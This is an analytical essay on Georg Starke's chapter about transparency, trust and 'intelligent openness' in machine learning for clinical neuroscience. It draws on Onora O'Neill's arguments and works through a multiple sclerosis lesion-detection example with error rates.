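# Georg Starke on transparency and trust in machine learning for clinical neuroscience

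## What is the chapter about, and which view does it oppose?

Georg Starke's *The Emperor's New Clothes?* (2021) is a book chapter on the ethics of medical software that learns from data, especially software that reads brain scans. It opposes the view, held by many writers, that such software can earn the trust of doctors and patients only if people can see how it works. Starke argues that disclosure alone doesn't make a program trustworthy, and that an obsession with it can push aside more basic duties, such as the duty not to deceive. He takes much of this argument from the British philosopher Onora O'Neill, along with her alternative of "intelligent openness", or communication that others can check and challenge.

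Starke trained as a physician and a philosopher. His Technical University of Munich staff profile, *Dr. med. Dr. phil. Georg Starke MPhil*, lists a medical doctorate on the neural correlates of human fear, a Cambridge master's degree in the history and philosophy of science, and a second doctorate, on trust in medical AI, which he finished at the University of Basel in 2022. He wrote the chapter at Basel's Institute for Biomedical Ethics, later worked at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, and then returned to Munich. The chapter fills pages 183 to 196 of *Clinical Neurotechnology Meets Artificial Intelligence*, which Springer published in March 2021 in its Advances in Neuroethics series. Starke also included it in his Basel thesis. It is a philosophical essay and reports no new experiments.

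The title comes from Hans Christian Andersen's tale "The Emperor's New Clothes." Two swindlers sell an emperor clothes that they say are invisible to anyone stupid or unfit for office. No one at court admits to seeing nothing, and the emperor parades naked until a child says so aloud. Starke compares calls for transparency to these clothes, saying they are too thin to cover the ethical problems of machine learning in the clinic.

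### Machine learning, brain scans and black boxes

Starke uses the computer scientist Tom Mitchell's definition of machine learning, in which a program learns if its performance at a set of tasks T, scored by a measure P, improves with experience E. Suppose the task is to sort magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans by whether the person will develop a psychosis. The experience is then a collection of older scans with known outcomes, and the measure might be the share of new scans that the program sorts correctly. The program starts from a mathematical model with adjustable numbers, compares its predictions with the known outcomes, and changes the numbers to reduce its errors, so nobody writes down a rule for telling the two groups apart.

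The definition covers very different methods. A support vector machine finds the boundary that best separates two groups of cases, while an artificial neural network passes the data through layers of simple calculations. Neuroimaging is equally varied and includes every technique that produces an image of the brain, from computed tomography and MRI to maps computed from electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity at the scalp.

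A doctor can easily follow some learned models, such as a formula that adds up five risk factors with known weights. But a large neural network may contain millions of adjusted numbers, and hardly any of them corresponds to something a doctor would recognise, such as the thickness of the cortex. Such a network is called a "black box" because people can print out all the numbers and still be unable to follow how it gets from a scan to a result. Sheu (2020), in *Illuminating the Black Box*, described that reputation as a key concern for the wider use of deep (many-layered) neural networks in psychiatric research. Vayena, Blasimme and Cohen (2018), in *Machine learning in medicine*, went further and wrote of algorithms whose inner logic remains hidden even to their developers. Starke adds that some programs keep updating their models as new data arrive, so someone who understands today's version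 well may still be unable to predict how next year's will behave.

### From the laboratory to the clinic

Most of the uses Starke lists were not yet in clinical use when he wrote. Researchers had built models to identify people at risk of psychosis, predict the course of multiple sclerosis, give a prognosis in Alzheimer's dementia and suggest the best drug for a patient with major depression. Starke expected that doctors would "certainly" come to treat patients on such recommendations. But in *Computing schizophrenia* (2020), Starke, De Clercq and colleagues found that no application of machine learning was yet standard clinical practice in psychiatry. In *Machine learning for psychiatry* (2020), Hedderich and Eickhoff described the field as mostly proof-of-concept studies on old data, often from public repositories. Most of these studies also tested only whether a patient had a particular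 disease, whereas a psychiatrist has to weigh several possible diagnoses that may occur together.

Starke thinks the most important division among these projects is between research and clinical use. He imagines a study that applies machine learning to diffusion-weighted MRI, a scan that traces the brain's wiring, to divide people with schizophrenia into new subtypes. The study does not wrong its participants, because they already have their diagnosis and their treatment does not depend on the experimental label, though critics might complain that the subtypes are artefacts which psychiatrists will come to treat as natural kinds. In a clinic, the same kind of program can miss a life-threatening illness or give a wrong diagnosis that leads to wrong or delayed treatment. Starke cites IBM's Watson as a warning, because it recommended dangerous treatments to cancer doctors. People demand transparency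 mainly in response to clinical errors of this kind.

### What "transparency" means

The word "transparency" has two incompatible meanings. In computer science, a process is transparent when the user does not notice it, such as an update that makes a text editor run faster without changing how it looks. In business ethics and information ethics, transparency means visibility, especially of information that somebody has chosen to disclose. Turilli and Floridi (2009) called the two meanings irreconcilable in *The ethics of information transparency* and set aside the computer science one, and Starke does the same.

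Even the second sense is loose. "Algorithmic transparency" usually means that people can see and examine the internal workings of a program. Starke also quotes a minimal definition from O'Neill and a co-author, in which transparency only means putting content in the public domain. A company that posts its source code online meets this definition even if no reader can understand the code. Starke mainly criticizes this minimal sense, which matters when judging his criticism because many of the people he opposes want a richer kind of transparency.

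Starke also draws on Albert Meijer, a scholar of public administration, who holds that modern transparency is mediated by computers. Starke takes three features of this transparency from *Understanding modern transparency* (2009). Information flows only from the discloser to the public, without the exchange of a public meeting. It arrives without the context in which it arose. It also consists largely of measurements, which leaves out whatever is hard to quantify. An accuracy score on a hospital's website would have all three features. A patient could read it but not question it, and might learn nothing about whose scans went into it.

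Meijer's position is milder than this use of it suggests. In his abstract, he attributes the fear that one-way, decontextualised disclosure will reduce societal trust to opponents with a "premodern" outlook, who prize face-to-face contact. He contrasts them with "modern" supporters, who expect better information to make society more rational, and "postmodern" writers interested in the aesthetics of disclosure. Meijer himself recommends a variety of transparency systems to maximise trust.

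Explainability differs from transparency, although writers often conflate them. A program is explainable to the degree that people can account for its outputs in terms they understand, and developers often add special techniques to make this possible. A neural network with published code and parameters is transparent in the minimal sense, yet it may be impossible to say why it flagged a particular scan. Conversely, a firm can keep its program secret and still list the factors that weighed most in each result. Starke does not firmly distinguish the two concepts. He treats the lack of "comprehensive explanations" of a program's inner workings as a conflict with the ideal of transparency.

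### The case for transparency

The view that Starke opposes has good arguments behind it, and the argument from bias is perhaps the easiest to understand. A model learns the patterns in its training data, including unjust and accidental ones. Vayena and colleagues distinguish data that misrepresent the true distribution of disease, such as American records shaped by a long-standing overdiagnosis of schizophrenia in African Americans, from data with too few members of some group. An algorithm trained mostly on older white men, for example, would make poor predictions for younger black women. Hedderich and Eickhoff give an example closer to brain imaging. If many of the depressed patients in a training set suffered childhood trauma, the model may learn to detect the effects of trauma on the brain instead of those of depression, and will then classify a depressed person without such a history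 as healthy. They want doctors to follow up misclassified cases and find out what the algorithm detected, which they say requires "sufficient transparency". If no one can examine how the model works, such an error may go unnoticed and uncorrected.

A related worry is that no one may be held accountable when an unexplainable program harms a patient. The doctor can blame the software, the hospital can blame the manufacturer, and the manufacturer can blame a model that learned on its own. Starke acknowledges these "gaps in responsibility", which may also have legal consequences. Visible workings and records would help a court or regulator establish who made which choice.

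Another argument concerns the patient's consent. Doctors must tell patients the basic facts about their treatment, and Vayena and colleagues reason that doctors cannot do this without understanding at least the fundamental workings of their devices. They imagine a product that predicts genetic mutations from images of tumour tissue, while its users know neither which features of the image the prediction depends on nor what biology might connect those features to the genes. A doctor who chose a cancer drug on that basis would have little to say to a patient who asked why. They conclude that developers must communicate the general logic of the program's decisions to doctors. This demand falls well short of full disclosure, and it already concerns what the recipient understands. Vayena and colleagues also ask for data protection, fairness and effective regulation, so they do not treat transparency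 as sufficient.

Turilli and Floridi provide the general idea behind these arguments. They say that transparency is a "pro-ethical" condition, meaning that it can enable or impair ethical principles but is not one itself. Some principles, such as accountability, safety, welfare and informed consent, depend on information. Others, such as privacy and copyright, regulate its flow, and disclosure supports these by telling people what the restrictions are. The recall of 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to blow-outs illustrates how safety depends on information, since drivers could protect themselves only once they knew about the problem.

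Starke cites the two as authorities for the claim that transparency will "guarantee" patients' safety, but this overstates their position. They argue that false, partial or excessive disclosure damages the principles that good disclosure supports, and they give the collapse of the energy company Enron as an example. They write that a blanket policy of full disclosure does not "guarantee positive ethical implications". They also want organisations to disclose how they produced their information, because readers cannot tell from the finished figures alone whether they were gathered fairly or accurately. On these points they agree with Starke more than they oppose him.

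Walter, Alizadeh and colleagues (2019) make a much stronger claim in their review of the field, *Translational machine learning for psychiatric neuroimaging*. Starke quotes them as calling transparency "both necessary and sufficient" for a program that supports doctors' decisions to keep patients safe and obtain legal certification. Taken literally, this would keep every black box out of the clinic, and a program with visible workings would need no further proof that it is safe. The second implication is hard to accept, because a formula that everyone can read may still predict badly. Starke does not report what Walter and colleagues meant by "transparency". Their claim would be far more reasonable if they meant the word to cover a program's test results and the origin of its data. Their abstract instead emphasises methods that make predictions generalise and that work for the single patient.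 The quotation is good evidence of how much weight some authors have put on the word "transparency", but it does not represent everything this side believes.

Official bodies have endorsed transparency more cautiously. In its 2019 guidelines for "trustworthy AI", the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence made transparency one of seven key requirements, which implies that the group thought it necessary but not sufficient.

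### Trust and trustworthiness

All these arguments are supposed to lead to trust, which matters for practical reasons. Vayena and colleagues cite a British survey in which 63% of adults were uncomfortable with personal data being used to improve healthcare and opposed AI taking over doctors' and nurses' usual tasks. In a German study, 83% of medical students expected AI to improve medicine, but 56% did not believe it would deliver conclusive diagnoses in, for instance, imaging exams.

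Starke treats trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with regard to X. His example is a neighbour who waters his flowers while he is on holiday. He trusts her with the flowers because he thinks she knows how to treat plants and will actually come. He might not trust her with his dog, since she cannot stand dogs. Trust, on this account, depends on beliefs about competence and commitment. It does not require goodwill, since the neighbour may find him annoying and still water the flowers because she likes the view of his balcony. Here Starke sides with O'Neill against the philosopher Annette Baier.

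Trust also requires uncertainty. If Starke could water the flowers himself, or control everything the neighbour did, he would not need to trust her. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann described trust as a way of coping with risk that is itself risky. Baier used the possibility of betrayal to distinguish trust from mere reliance. For example, people rely on a shelf to hold their books, but they are not betrayed when it falls.

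Trustworthiness differs from trust. Patients can trust a quack and distrust an excellent surgeon, so a campaign that only raised the level of trust might harm them. Starke holds that the more pressing task for practical ethics is to find out whether an agent, institution or procedure deserves trust. Incompetence, deception, abuse of power and interests that conflict with those of the person who trusts all count against trustworthiness. This standard is easy to apply to a hospital or a manufacturer but harder to apply to software, because it is unclear what it would mean for a program to be committed to a patient's recovery. Starke extends the term "trustworthy" to procedures without settling this question.

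Starke uses these terms to reconstruct the opposing argument, which holds that transparency gives people more knowledge about a procedure, that this knowledge reduces the uncertainty involved in trusting it, and that the procedure therefore becomes more trustworthy. Vayena and colleagues make the link explicit when they write that a lack of transparency can reduce the trustworthiness of a program's assessments. Starke accepts that this happens in some cases but denies that the connection is as simple as people assume. The last step is weak because the knowledge belongs to the patient or doctor, whereas competence depends on the program and the people who built it. Publishing the details of a model does not itself make the model better at sorting scans. Disclosure can improve it only indirectly, for instance when an outside expert who can understand the published material finds a fault and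 the makers repair it.

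## Why does Starke deny that transparency produces trust?

Starke takes one argument from each of three works by Onora O'Neill: her book *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, which she wrote with the philosopher Neil Manson. O'Neill was writing about medicine and public life in general, and according to Starke, nobody had yet applied her arguments to machine learning in the clinic.

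### The culture of suspicion

Over recent decades, doctors have largely stopped deciding on their patients' behalf and have started asking for informed consent. In *Autonomy and Trust in Bioethics* (2002), O'Neill remarks that public trust in medicine "has seemingly faltered", although one might expect this change to increase it. She connects the apparent decline with what sociologists such as Ulrich Beck call the "risk society", where people worry about the hidden dangers of large and remote technical systems. She doubts that these people face worse dangers than earlier generations, who could do little about endemic tuberculosis or contaminated water. Rather, people now perceive risk differently, or at least say they do.

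Starke applies this to medical technology. Suppose that the public generally distrusts new devices, and a company publishes the details of a program that reads brain scans. People who suspect the company will probably suspect its publications too, whereas a more trusting public might find the same details reassuring. The argument runs as follows:

1. Disclosure increases people's trust only if they believe what they read or hear.
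2. People who distrust a source tend not to believe what it discloses.
3. Therefore, disclosure increases trust only where people already have some trust.

Starke calls this a paradox, but it looks less like one because patients need to trust someone, not necessarily the manufacturer. A patient who distrusts the manufacturer may still trust her neurologist, or a university team that has tested the program, to tell her what the published results are worth. O'Neill's wording allows for this. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), a set of excerpts from the Reith Lectures, she sees little reason to expect transparency to increase trust unless people already trust those who "sort, process and assess" the information. She also describes how trust grows gradually, as people ask a few questions, place a little trust, and then extend or withdraw it depending on how others perform.

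The phrase "culture of suspicion" comes from O'Neill's lectures, but Starke uses it for a public mood that weakens the effect of disclosure, while O'Neill uses it mainly to cast doubt on the supposed crisis of trust. She notes that the British told pollsters they distrusted hospital consultants and the police, yet were cross when hospitals delayed their operations and still called the police when they were in trouble. She also blames part of the suspicion on the flood of information, because people who cannot check what they read become cynical. Both accounts may be true, in which case bad disclosure would increase suspicion, which would make disclosure even less effective. But if suspicious people go on using hospitals and medicines, as O'Neill thinks, their suspicion is a smaller obstacle to medical software than Starke suggests.

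### The fall in trust from 73% to 34%

Starke supports this argument with one statistic. Public trust in the American medical profession fell from 73% in 1966 to 34% in 2012, although doctors and hospitals were doing far more to inform patients by the end of that period. The figures come from a 2014 article by Blendon, Benson and Hero in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and they give the share of Americans who had great confidence in the profession's leaders. A patient can lose confidence in those leaders and still trust her own doctor, so the figures do not measure trust in doctors' explanations or in software.

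Even if trust were measured perfectly, a decline would not show that transparency had failed. Rising costs, scandals or a wider loss of faith in institutions could have lowered trust, which might have fallen further without the reforms. Hospitals and legislators could also have introduced disclosure rules because patients had become distrustful. To find the effect of disclosure, researchers would have to compare similar patients who did and did not receive it. The figures could refute the claim, which hardly anyone believes, that more disclosure always raises trust whatever else happens.

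A further difficulty for Starke is that if the decline in trust counted against transparency, it would also count against informed consent. Many of the reforms since the 1960s gave patients information about their own treatment and the right to refuse it, which is much closer to the communication O'Neill favours than to posting data online.

O'Neill makes a similar inference in the lectures, observing that "trust seemingly has receded as transparency has advanced". This inference fits poorly with her own doubts about polls. She compares repeated reports of distrust to an echo, which does not prove that the words it repeats are true.

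### Deception and information dumping

In the lectures, O'Neill also argues that deception damages trust, and she distinguishes it from honest error. Deceivers mislead on purpose and so interfere with other people's plans, whereas a passer-by who gives a stranger the wrong directions by mistake is irritating but has betrayed nobody. Secrecy is often harmless by comparison. Close relatives trust one another without disclosing all their finances or love affairs, and patients have traditionally trusted doctors to keep what they learn confidential.

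Starke's second argument rests on this contrast:

1. Deliberate deception destroys trust, but secrecy as such does not.
2. Publishing more information reduces secrecy, but it need not reduce deception and can even be a way of deceiving.
3. Therefore, publishing more information does not by itself remove what destroys trust, and it may make matters worse.

O'Neill supports the second premise in two ways. People who know that the public will read their words may be less honest, as employers are when they write bland references. Large releases can also produce "a flood of unsorted information and misinformation", which confuses readers who cannot sort it. Starke describes a more sinister version, in which an organisation claims to be transparent while burying readers in data so that they miss what matters. Deception, as O'Neill defines it, requires intent. A company that publishes ten thousand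 pages of test records to hide one failed trial therefore deceives its readers, but a company that publishes the same pages because a regulator demanded them does not, even if patients end up just as confused.

The argument separates secrecy from deception too sharply. O'Neill admits that some secrecy supports deception, but also writes that transparency reduces deception only if somebody has already deceived. That seems wrong, because the prospect of inspection can deter people from deceiving in the first place. A firm that must hand over all its test results has less to gain from advertising a false accuracy figure. Starke grants that full disclosure can make people and institutions more trustworthy, particularly after deception. His more defensible complaint is that people who focus only on transparency may neglect more basic duties, such as honesty.

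He adds that an obsession with transparency can undermine trust, which he compares to a plant that cannot grow if people keep uprooting it. O'Neill's best evidence for such harm comes from British public services. Hospitals had to cut waiting lists even where other measures were medically more important, schools had reason to choose the exam board with the easier papers, and doctors complained that record-keeping took time from listening to patients. A software developer whom buyers judge by one published accuracy score has a similar reason to choose an easy set of test scans. But these harms come from targets and rankings, so they do not show that a company does damage by publishing its program's code or test results.

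### Consent and the LSD example

The third argument concerns the person who receives the information. In most sentences, two names for the same thing can be swapped without changing whether the sentence is true. If water boils at 100 degrees, so does H₂O. This fails in sentences about what somebody believes, wants or agrees to, which Willard Van Orman Quine called "referentially opaque". O'Neill applies this to medicine in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001), arguing that people consent to a proposal under some description, and that their consent does not extend to its logical implications, consequences or finer details. For example, someone may agree to a genetic test without having agreed to receive bad news, because nobody explained what a positive result would mean.

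Manson and O'Neill illustrate the point with a case from the bioethicists Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, which Starke repeats. A researcher asks a volunteer to take lysergic acid diethylamide as part of a study, and she agrees. She would have refused if he had asked her to take LSD, although LSD is the same substance. "She agreed to take lysergic acid diethylamide" is therefore true, while "She agreed to take LSD" is false. The researcher named the drug correctly, and any chemist would have understood him. But the volunteer never learned the one fact that would have changed her mind, which is that this was the drug she knew as LSD. In outline:

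1. A person consents to a procedure only under descriptions that she understands.
2. Someone can describe a procedure to her accurately in terms that she does not understand.
3. Therefore, an accurate description does not guarantee that she has consented to what will happen to her.

Starke concludes that a researcher who puts only the technical name on a consent form could be guilty of wilful deception, and so could someone who merely publishes incomprehensible source code for a medical program. In both cases the information is true and available, but the person it concerns cannot use it.

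The two cases also differ, because the researcher knows a plain word for the drug and avoids it, whereas the developers of a black box have no plain description of how it works to offer. A consent form is meant for the volunteer, while code in a public repository is mainly useful to programmers, who can run it and look for faults. Publishing code becomes deceptive when a company offers it to patients as an answer to their questions, or uses it to avoid admitting something simple, such as that the program performs badly on scans from older machines. Starke accepts part of this, since he calls publishing source code "certainly commendable" in research.

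The argument is about consent, so linking it to trust takes another step, which O'Neill provides in *Some limits of informed consent* (2003). She values consent there because it assures patients that nobody has deceived or coerced them. Patients can rarely get this assurance by checking everything themselves. In her article on genetics, O'Neill expects medical information to overwhelm even people with scientific training, and she rejects more fine print as a remedy. Patients therefore have to rely on a doctor or researcher to pick out the facts that matter to them and explain those facts in words they know. This supports the earlier conclusion that disclosure presupposes trust, and does so better than the culture of suspicion, because it applies even to patients who are not suspicious.

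### How much the arguments prove

Starke opposes beliefs that "inextricably link transparency and trustworthiness". The objection could be that disclosure does not reliably cause trust, that it is not sufficient for trustworthiness, that it is not necessary for trustworthiness, or that it can do harm.

Starke's best-supported claim is that transparency is not sufficient for trust. The researcher with his technical name and the company with its ten thousand pages both disclose the truth, but neither deserves trust. Most of Starke's own conclusions are of this kind, as when he calls disclosure "too little" or denies that it can "guarantee" trustworthiness. But many of his opponents would agree with the claim. It contradicts Walter and colleagues, but not the European Commission's expert group.

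Whether disclosure causes trust is a question of psychology. O'Neill's account of suspicion offers a plausible mechanism, but experiments are needed to find out how often disclosure works and for whom. Starke also conflates trust with trustworthiness here. He concludes from the reactions of a suspicious public that disclosure which could make a procedure more *trustworthy* seems to presuppose trust. But public suspicion only affects whether people believe in a well-tested program and cannot make the program less competent.

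The chapter contains hardly any argument that a program could deserve trust without transparency. O'Neill's examples of families and doctors show that trust does not require complete openness, but she also insists that people need information, and the means to judge it, to place trust reasonably. A surgeon who keeps no records may deserve trust, but a new patient cannot know this. Starke's alternative also requires accessible information, so he cannot think disclosure is unnecessary. He could still argue that doctors need not see inside a model if they can see how well it performs, but he does not develop this argument in the chapter. He also concedes, following the philosopher Stephen John, that people now expect transparency so strongly that openly refusing it could damage trust.

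As for harm, O'Neill's mechanisms are credible, but Starke gives no case in which disclosing how a medical program works made patients worse off.

### Can anyone trust a program?

In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) objects to any talk of trust in this debate, arguing that people can rely on software but cannot trust it. To illustrate the difference, he imagines Stan, a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave her house at nine every Monday, and Brendan, a patient in chronic pain who has confidence in the family doctor who has supported him for 15 years. Both men count on someone else's behaviour, but it would be odd to say that Stan trusts the homeowner.

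In the philosophical literature, Hatherley finds two explanations of the difference. Some philosophers hold that trust requires the right motives in the trusted person, such as goodwill, and software has no motives. Others hold that trust creates an obligation, and that people may blame the trusted person for failing to meet it. If a program's misdiagnosis leads to a patient's death, people blame the designers, the hospital or the supervising doctor, because it makes no sense to blame the program. Hatherley therefore prefers to speak of "reliable AI". He thinks the distinction matters in practice, because doctors may have to defer to programs that outperform them, and patients would then depend on something that cannot take responsibility for them.

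Part of this objection doesn't apply to Starke, because his account of trust leaves out goodwill. But his account does include commitment, and he quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin, who held that we trust people when we think it is in their interest to take our interests seriously. Hatherley also quotes Hardin, who said he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to serve his interests.

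In *Intentional machines* (2022), Starke and his co-authors argued against the claims that people cannot trust medical AI and that they should not. They think the "technically mediated intentions" in such systems make it reasonable to trust them. Drawing on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they divide trust into reliability, competence and intentions. In their model, a user should ask whether the system works under the specified conditions, how well it performs the task, and whether the aims its developers built into it are compatible with her own.

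Asking about aims is useful because a program might choose effective antidepressants for most patients and still favour the products of the firm that paid for it. A doctor who looked only at its success rate might not notice. But the developers hold the intentions in this example, and they are to blame. The model gives users a reason to ask about intentions, but it does not refute Hatherley's point about obligation, since a program cannot owe a patient anything.

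In a later article, *Misplaced Trust and Distrust*, Starke and the ethicist Marcello Ienca examined cases in which trust goes wrong. They define trust in medical AI as a user's disposition to give a system discretion over a medical task after assessing it. This thinner sense of trust does not mention motives, so it avoids much of Hatherley's objection. They then ask whether a person trusts or distrusts a system, whether the system is trustworthy, and whether the person's reasons are good. Only two of the eight combinations are sound: trusting a trustworthy system for good reasons and distrusting an untrustworthy one for good reasons. A user who trusts a good program merely because it is convenient has misplaced her trust, since the same habit will lead her to trust a bad one. Somebody who distrusts a good program because of an antisemitic fantasy about the company's chief executive is also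 mistaken. But a patient from an ethnic minority is right to distrust a program if she knows that its developers trained it only on data from other populations.

On this view, more trust is not good in itself, because people may trust for bad reasons. Even a reliable increase in trust would therefore not be enough to justify transparency. But the example of the minority patient also supports disclosure, since she can distrust the program for the right reason only because she has learned where its training data came from.

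Starke and Ienca also argue, as the chapter does not, that transparency is not always necessary for trustworthiness. They distinguish "internal" trustworthiness, which depends on reasoning that people can follow, from "external" trustworthiness, which depends on the system's observed behaviour, rigorous evaluation and proper regulation. A black box can have the external kind. If they are right, doctors do not always need to see how a program works, though somebody must still disclose how it performed and on whom.

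The chapter's argument does not need trust in the program itself. All three of O'Neill's arguments concern trust in people and institutions, namely the companies that publish, the experts who interpret and the researchers who ask for consent. Only they can deceive anyone. The conclusions about disclosure would be the same if one spoke only of relying on the program and trusting those who build, test and prescribe it. Hatherley's objection does not apply to this version, because he expressly sets aside trust in groups and institutions. The rewording also makes clear that a doctor needs separate evidence about the program's accuracy and its makers' honesty, since honest developers can build a poor model and dishonest ones can sell a good model for patients it does not suit.

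## What does Starke propose instead, and how would it work for brain scans?

Starke proposes replacing mere disclosure with "intelligent openness", a principle from O'Neill's book *From Principles to Practice* (2018). O'Neill writes that scientific communication should be "in principle accessible, intelligible and assessable for all others", so that they can check and challenge it. Starke calls his suggestion tentative and discusses it in only a few paragraphs.

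### An idea from open science

O'Neill had helped develop the idea six years earlier. She sat on the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), a report on how researchers should share their data. Citing a 2006 essay by O'Neill, the group thought that "mere disclosure" had very little value, and it set four requirements for useful openness.

Data are accessible if people can easily find them. They are intelligible if people who want to scrutinise them can understand them, so a scientist may have to explain the same data differently to a colleague, a specialist in another field and the public. They are assessable if recipients can judge the claims and the people making them. A reader should be able to tell whether a claim is speculation or rests on evidence, whether its source is competent, who paid for the work and who has competing interests. Data are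 usable if others, or at least other scientists, can work with them for their own purposes.

The report's leading example is an *E. coli* outbreak that began in Hamburg in May 2011, made about 4,000 people ill and killed more than 50. Scientists in China and Hamburg released a draft of the strain's genome under an open licence. Other researchers assembled it within 24 hours and filed two dozen reports on it within a week. They could do so because they knew how to read a genome, whereas a patient in Hamburg could have downloaded the same file without learning anything from it.

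O'Neill's later version, which Starke adopts, leaves out usability, though others kept it. In 2013, the G8 countries' science ministers and national academies asked for data that are discoverable, accessible, intelligible, assessable and usable, according to the Royal Society's *Science 2.0 consultation response* (2014). Leaving out usability matters for software because outsiders find many faults by running a program on their own data.

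The words "in principle" cause a bigger problem, because they make the standard too weak for a clinic. In *Science, Reasons and Normativity*, O'Neill (2013) argues that scientific claims are meant for everyone, so scientists must give reasons that anyone could in principle follow, even if many people lack the background to do so in practice. This is reasonable for science. But the consent form and the published code that Starke criticises would both meet this standard, because anybody could in principle learn enough chemistry to recognise lysergic acid diethylamide as LSD, or enough programming to read source code.

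Starke needs a standard tied to the people who will receive the information. O'Neill's *From Principles to Practice* contains one. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes her as asking for communication that is "intelligible to and assessable by intended audiences". Under the Royal Society's definition, what counts as intelligible also depends on the audience.

### New lesions in multiple sclerosis

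Starke suggests that a program could give doctors a weighted list of the inputs behind each recommendation, as some recommender systems outside medicine already do. He also suggests that it could highlight the parts of an image it treated as salient, such as new white matter lesions in a patient with multiple sclerosis (MS).

In MS, the immune system damages the insulation around nerve fibres. The damaged patches, or lesions, appear on MRI scans of the brain's white matter. New lesions are a sign of active disease and may lead a neurologist to change the treatment. Suppose a program compares last year's scan with today's and flags any new lesions. Its maker could disclose four things about it.

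| Disclosure | Accessible? | Intelligible? | Assessable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes, if anyone can download it | Only to programmers, and even they may not learn why a network flagged a scan | Only by experts who also have the trained model and suitable scans |
| Weighted list | Yes, if doctors receive it with each result | Yes, if the inputs are few and have clinical names | Only with evidence that the weights match the program's behaviour |
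| Highlighted lesion | Yes, if the doctor can open the image | Yes for a neurologist, and for a patient with some help | The doctor can check this flag but cannot work out the error rates from it |
| Error rates | Yes, if the maker publishes them | Yes, if the maker gives them as counts of patients | Only if readers know who ran the test and on whose scans |

Source code is the least useful of these to patients, but an auditor may need it. *The birth of modern science*, an article adopting the Royal Society's standard, asks researchers to release the code behind a published paper along with the data. For a neural network, the auditor also needs the numbers the network learned in training. She could then run the program on scans from her own hospital and count its mistakes.

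A weighted list might attribute 60% of a flag to a change in brightness, 30% to the size of the spot and 10% to its position (these figures are invented). A neurologist could object if the model of the scanner had a large weight. But many networks work directly on the brightness of hundreds of thousands of points, and a list of those would help nobody. *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability* (Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2023) describes a common workaround, in which developers run another algorithm beside the black box to produce explanations. The list is then only an estimate of what the program did, and may be wrong.

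Highlighting the lesion works better, because the neurologist can look at the same place on both scans and decide for herself. But Starke has picked an easy case. If a program predicted psychosis and highlighted part of the frontal lobe, the doctor might see nothing there that could confirm or refute the prediction. Even in MS, highlighting doesn't help with a lesion that the program missed.

It also leaves the doctor unaware of how often the program is wrong. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 follow-up scans contain new lesions, and that the program has a sensitivity and a specificity of 90%. Sensitivity is the share of scans with new lesions that the program flags, so it flags 90 of them and misses 10. Specificity is the share of scans without new lesions that it clears, so it clears 810 of them and wrongly flags 90. Half of its 180 flags are therefore wrong, but 810 of its 820 clear results are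 correct.

The share of flags that are right depends on how common new lesions are. If *p* is the proportion of scans that contain them, the share is:

(sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

With *p* at 0.1, this gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09), or 50%. In a clinic where 300 of 1,000 scans contain new lesions, 79% of the flags would be right, but where only 20 do, about 16% would be. A maker could truthfully advertise the program in the original example as "90% accurate", and many patients would still misunderstand what a flag meant for them. Counts such as "90 of 180" are probably clearer, and Joyce and colleagues recommend considering this format because it suits the way clinicians reason.

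### Scans are not photographs

Starke adds that the scan itself has already been processed. Roskies (2007), in *Are Neuroimages Like Photographs of the Brain?*, asked whether brain images deserve the confidence people place in photographs. A photograph shares many visible properties with its subject. People also have a good sense of how it would have looked if the subject had been different, and they can usually interpret it without knowing what the photographer believed.

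Roskies argued that functional MRI, which maps brain activity, differs from photography on all these points. The scanner picks up magnetic effects of changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind the brain activity by three to five seconds. Researchers then usually subtract the signal recorded during one task from that recorded during another, average many scans and choose a statistical test, and nobody can tell from the finished picture which choices they made.

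Roskies's argument applies only partly to MS, because neurologists look for lesions on structural scans, which show anatomy and involve no mental tasks. She acknowledged that brain imaging gives useful, if indirect, access to shape, extent and location. But the lesion program also compares two scans, and an old spot may look new if the hospital has replaced its scanner or the patient lay at a different angle. A neurologist can't assess the flag properly without knowing how the hospital made both images. Roskies expected specialists to understand such limits and worried mainly about everyone else. That worry applies to patients, whom a coloured outline on a scan may persuade more than it should.

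### The cost of refusing, and of telling

The other complication is that the public expects transparency, so refusing it openly is risky. Following John, Starke traces this expectation to a "folk philosophy of science", a popular picture of how good science works. He thinks intelligent openness offers a way to avoid this risk, because a hospital could promise something better than releasing raw data.

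John is an awkward ally for Starke, though, because he denies in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018) that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, reconstructs John's reasoning from the case of the climate scientists whose emails became public in 2009. Phrases such as "hide the decline" looked like fraud to outsiders, although the emails contained no evidence of it. People with a false picture of science may therefore reject sound claims once they see how scientists really work. John proposes to "well-lead" the public instead, glossing over complications so that people end up with the right beliefs.

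For the lesion program, this could mean praising its accuracy and not mentioning its false flags. O'Neill's objection to deception rules this out. Moore objects that well-leading works only on people who already trust the experts and don't know what the experts are doing. Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, also rejects John's position.

*Lying increases trust in science* argues that openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it. Its author regards the title as a problem to solve, not as advice. A hospital that met O'Neill's standard by telling patients that half of the flags were wrong might therefore lose trust. It should tell them anyway, because Starke's main concern is whether trust is deserved. But he also hopes that the change of focus will increase public trust, and it may lower trust in a program that makes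 many errors.

### An alternative to transparency?

Starke contrasts intelligent openness with transparency, but the people who drew up the standard did not. The Royal Society wrote that "this kind of transparency only works" when people can understand and assess what they receive. In *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), Brian Collins, an engineer in the working group, hoped for "a useful kind of transparency". Starke criticises transparency in a minimal sense that means little more than accessibility. Intelligent openness keeps accessibility and adds two further tests. Starke nearly admits this when he calls it a "related, yet more substantial rallying cry", and he praises the EU's 2019 guidelines for linking transparency to communication. His disagreement with Vayena and colleagues, who want developers to explain a program's general logic to doctors, is therefore mostly about the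 word "transparency".

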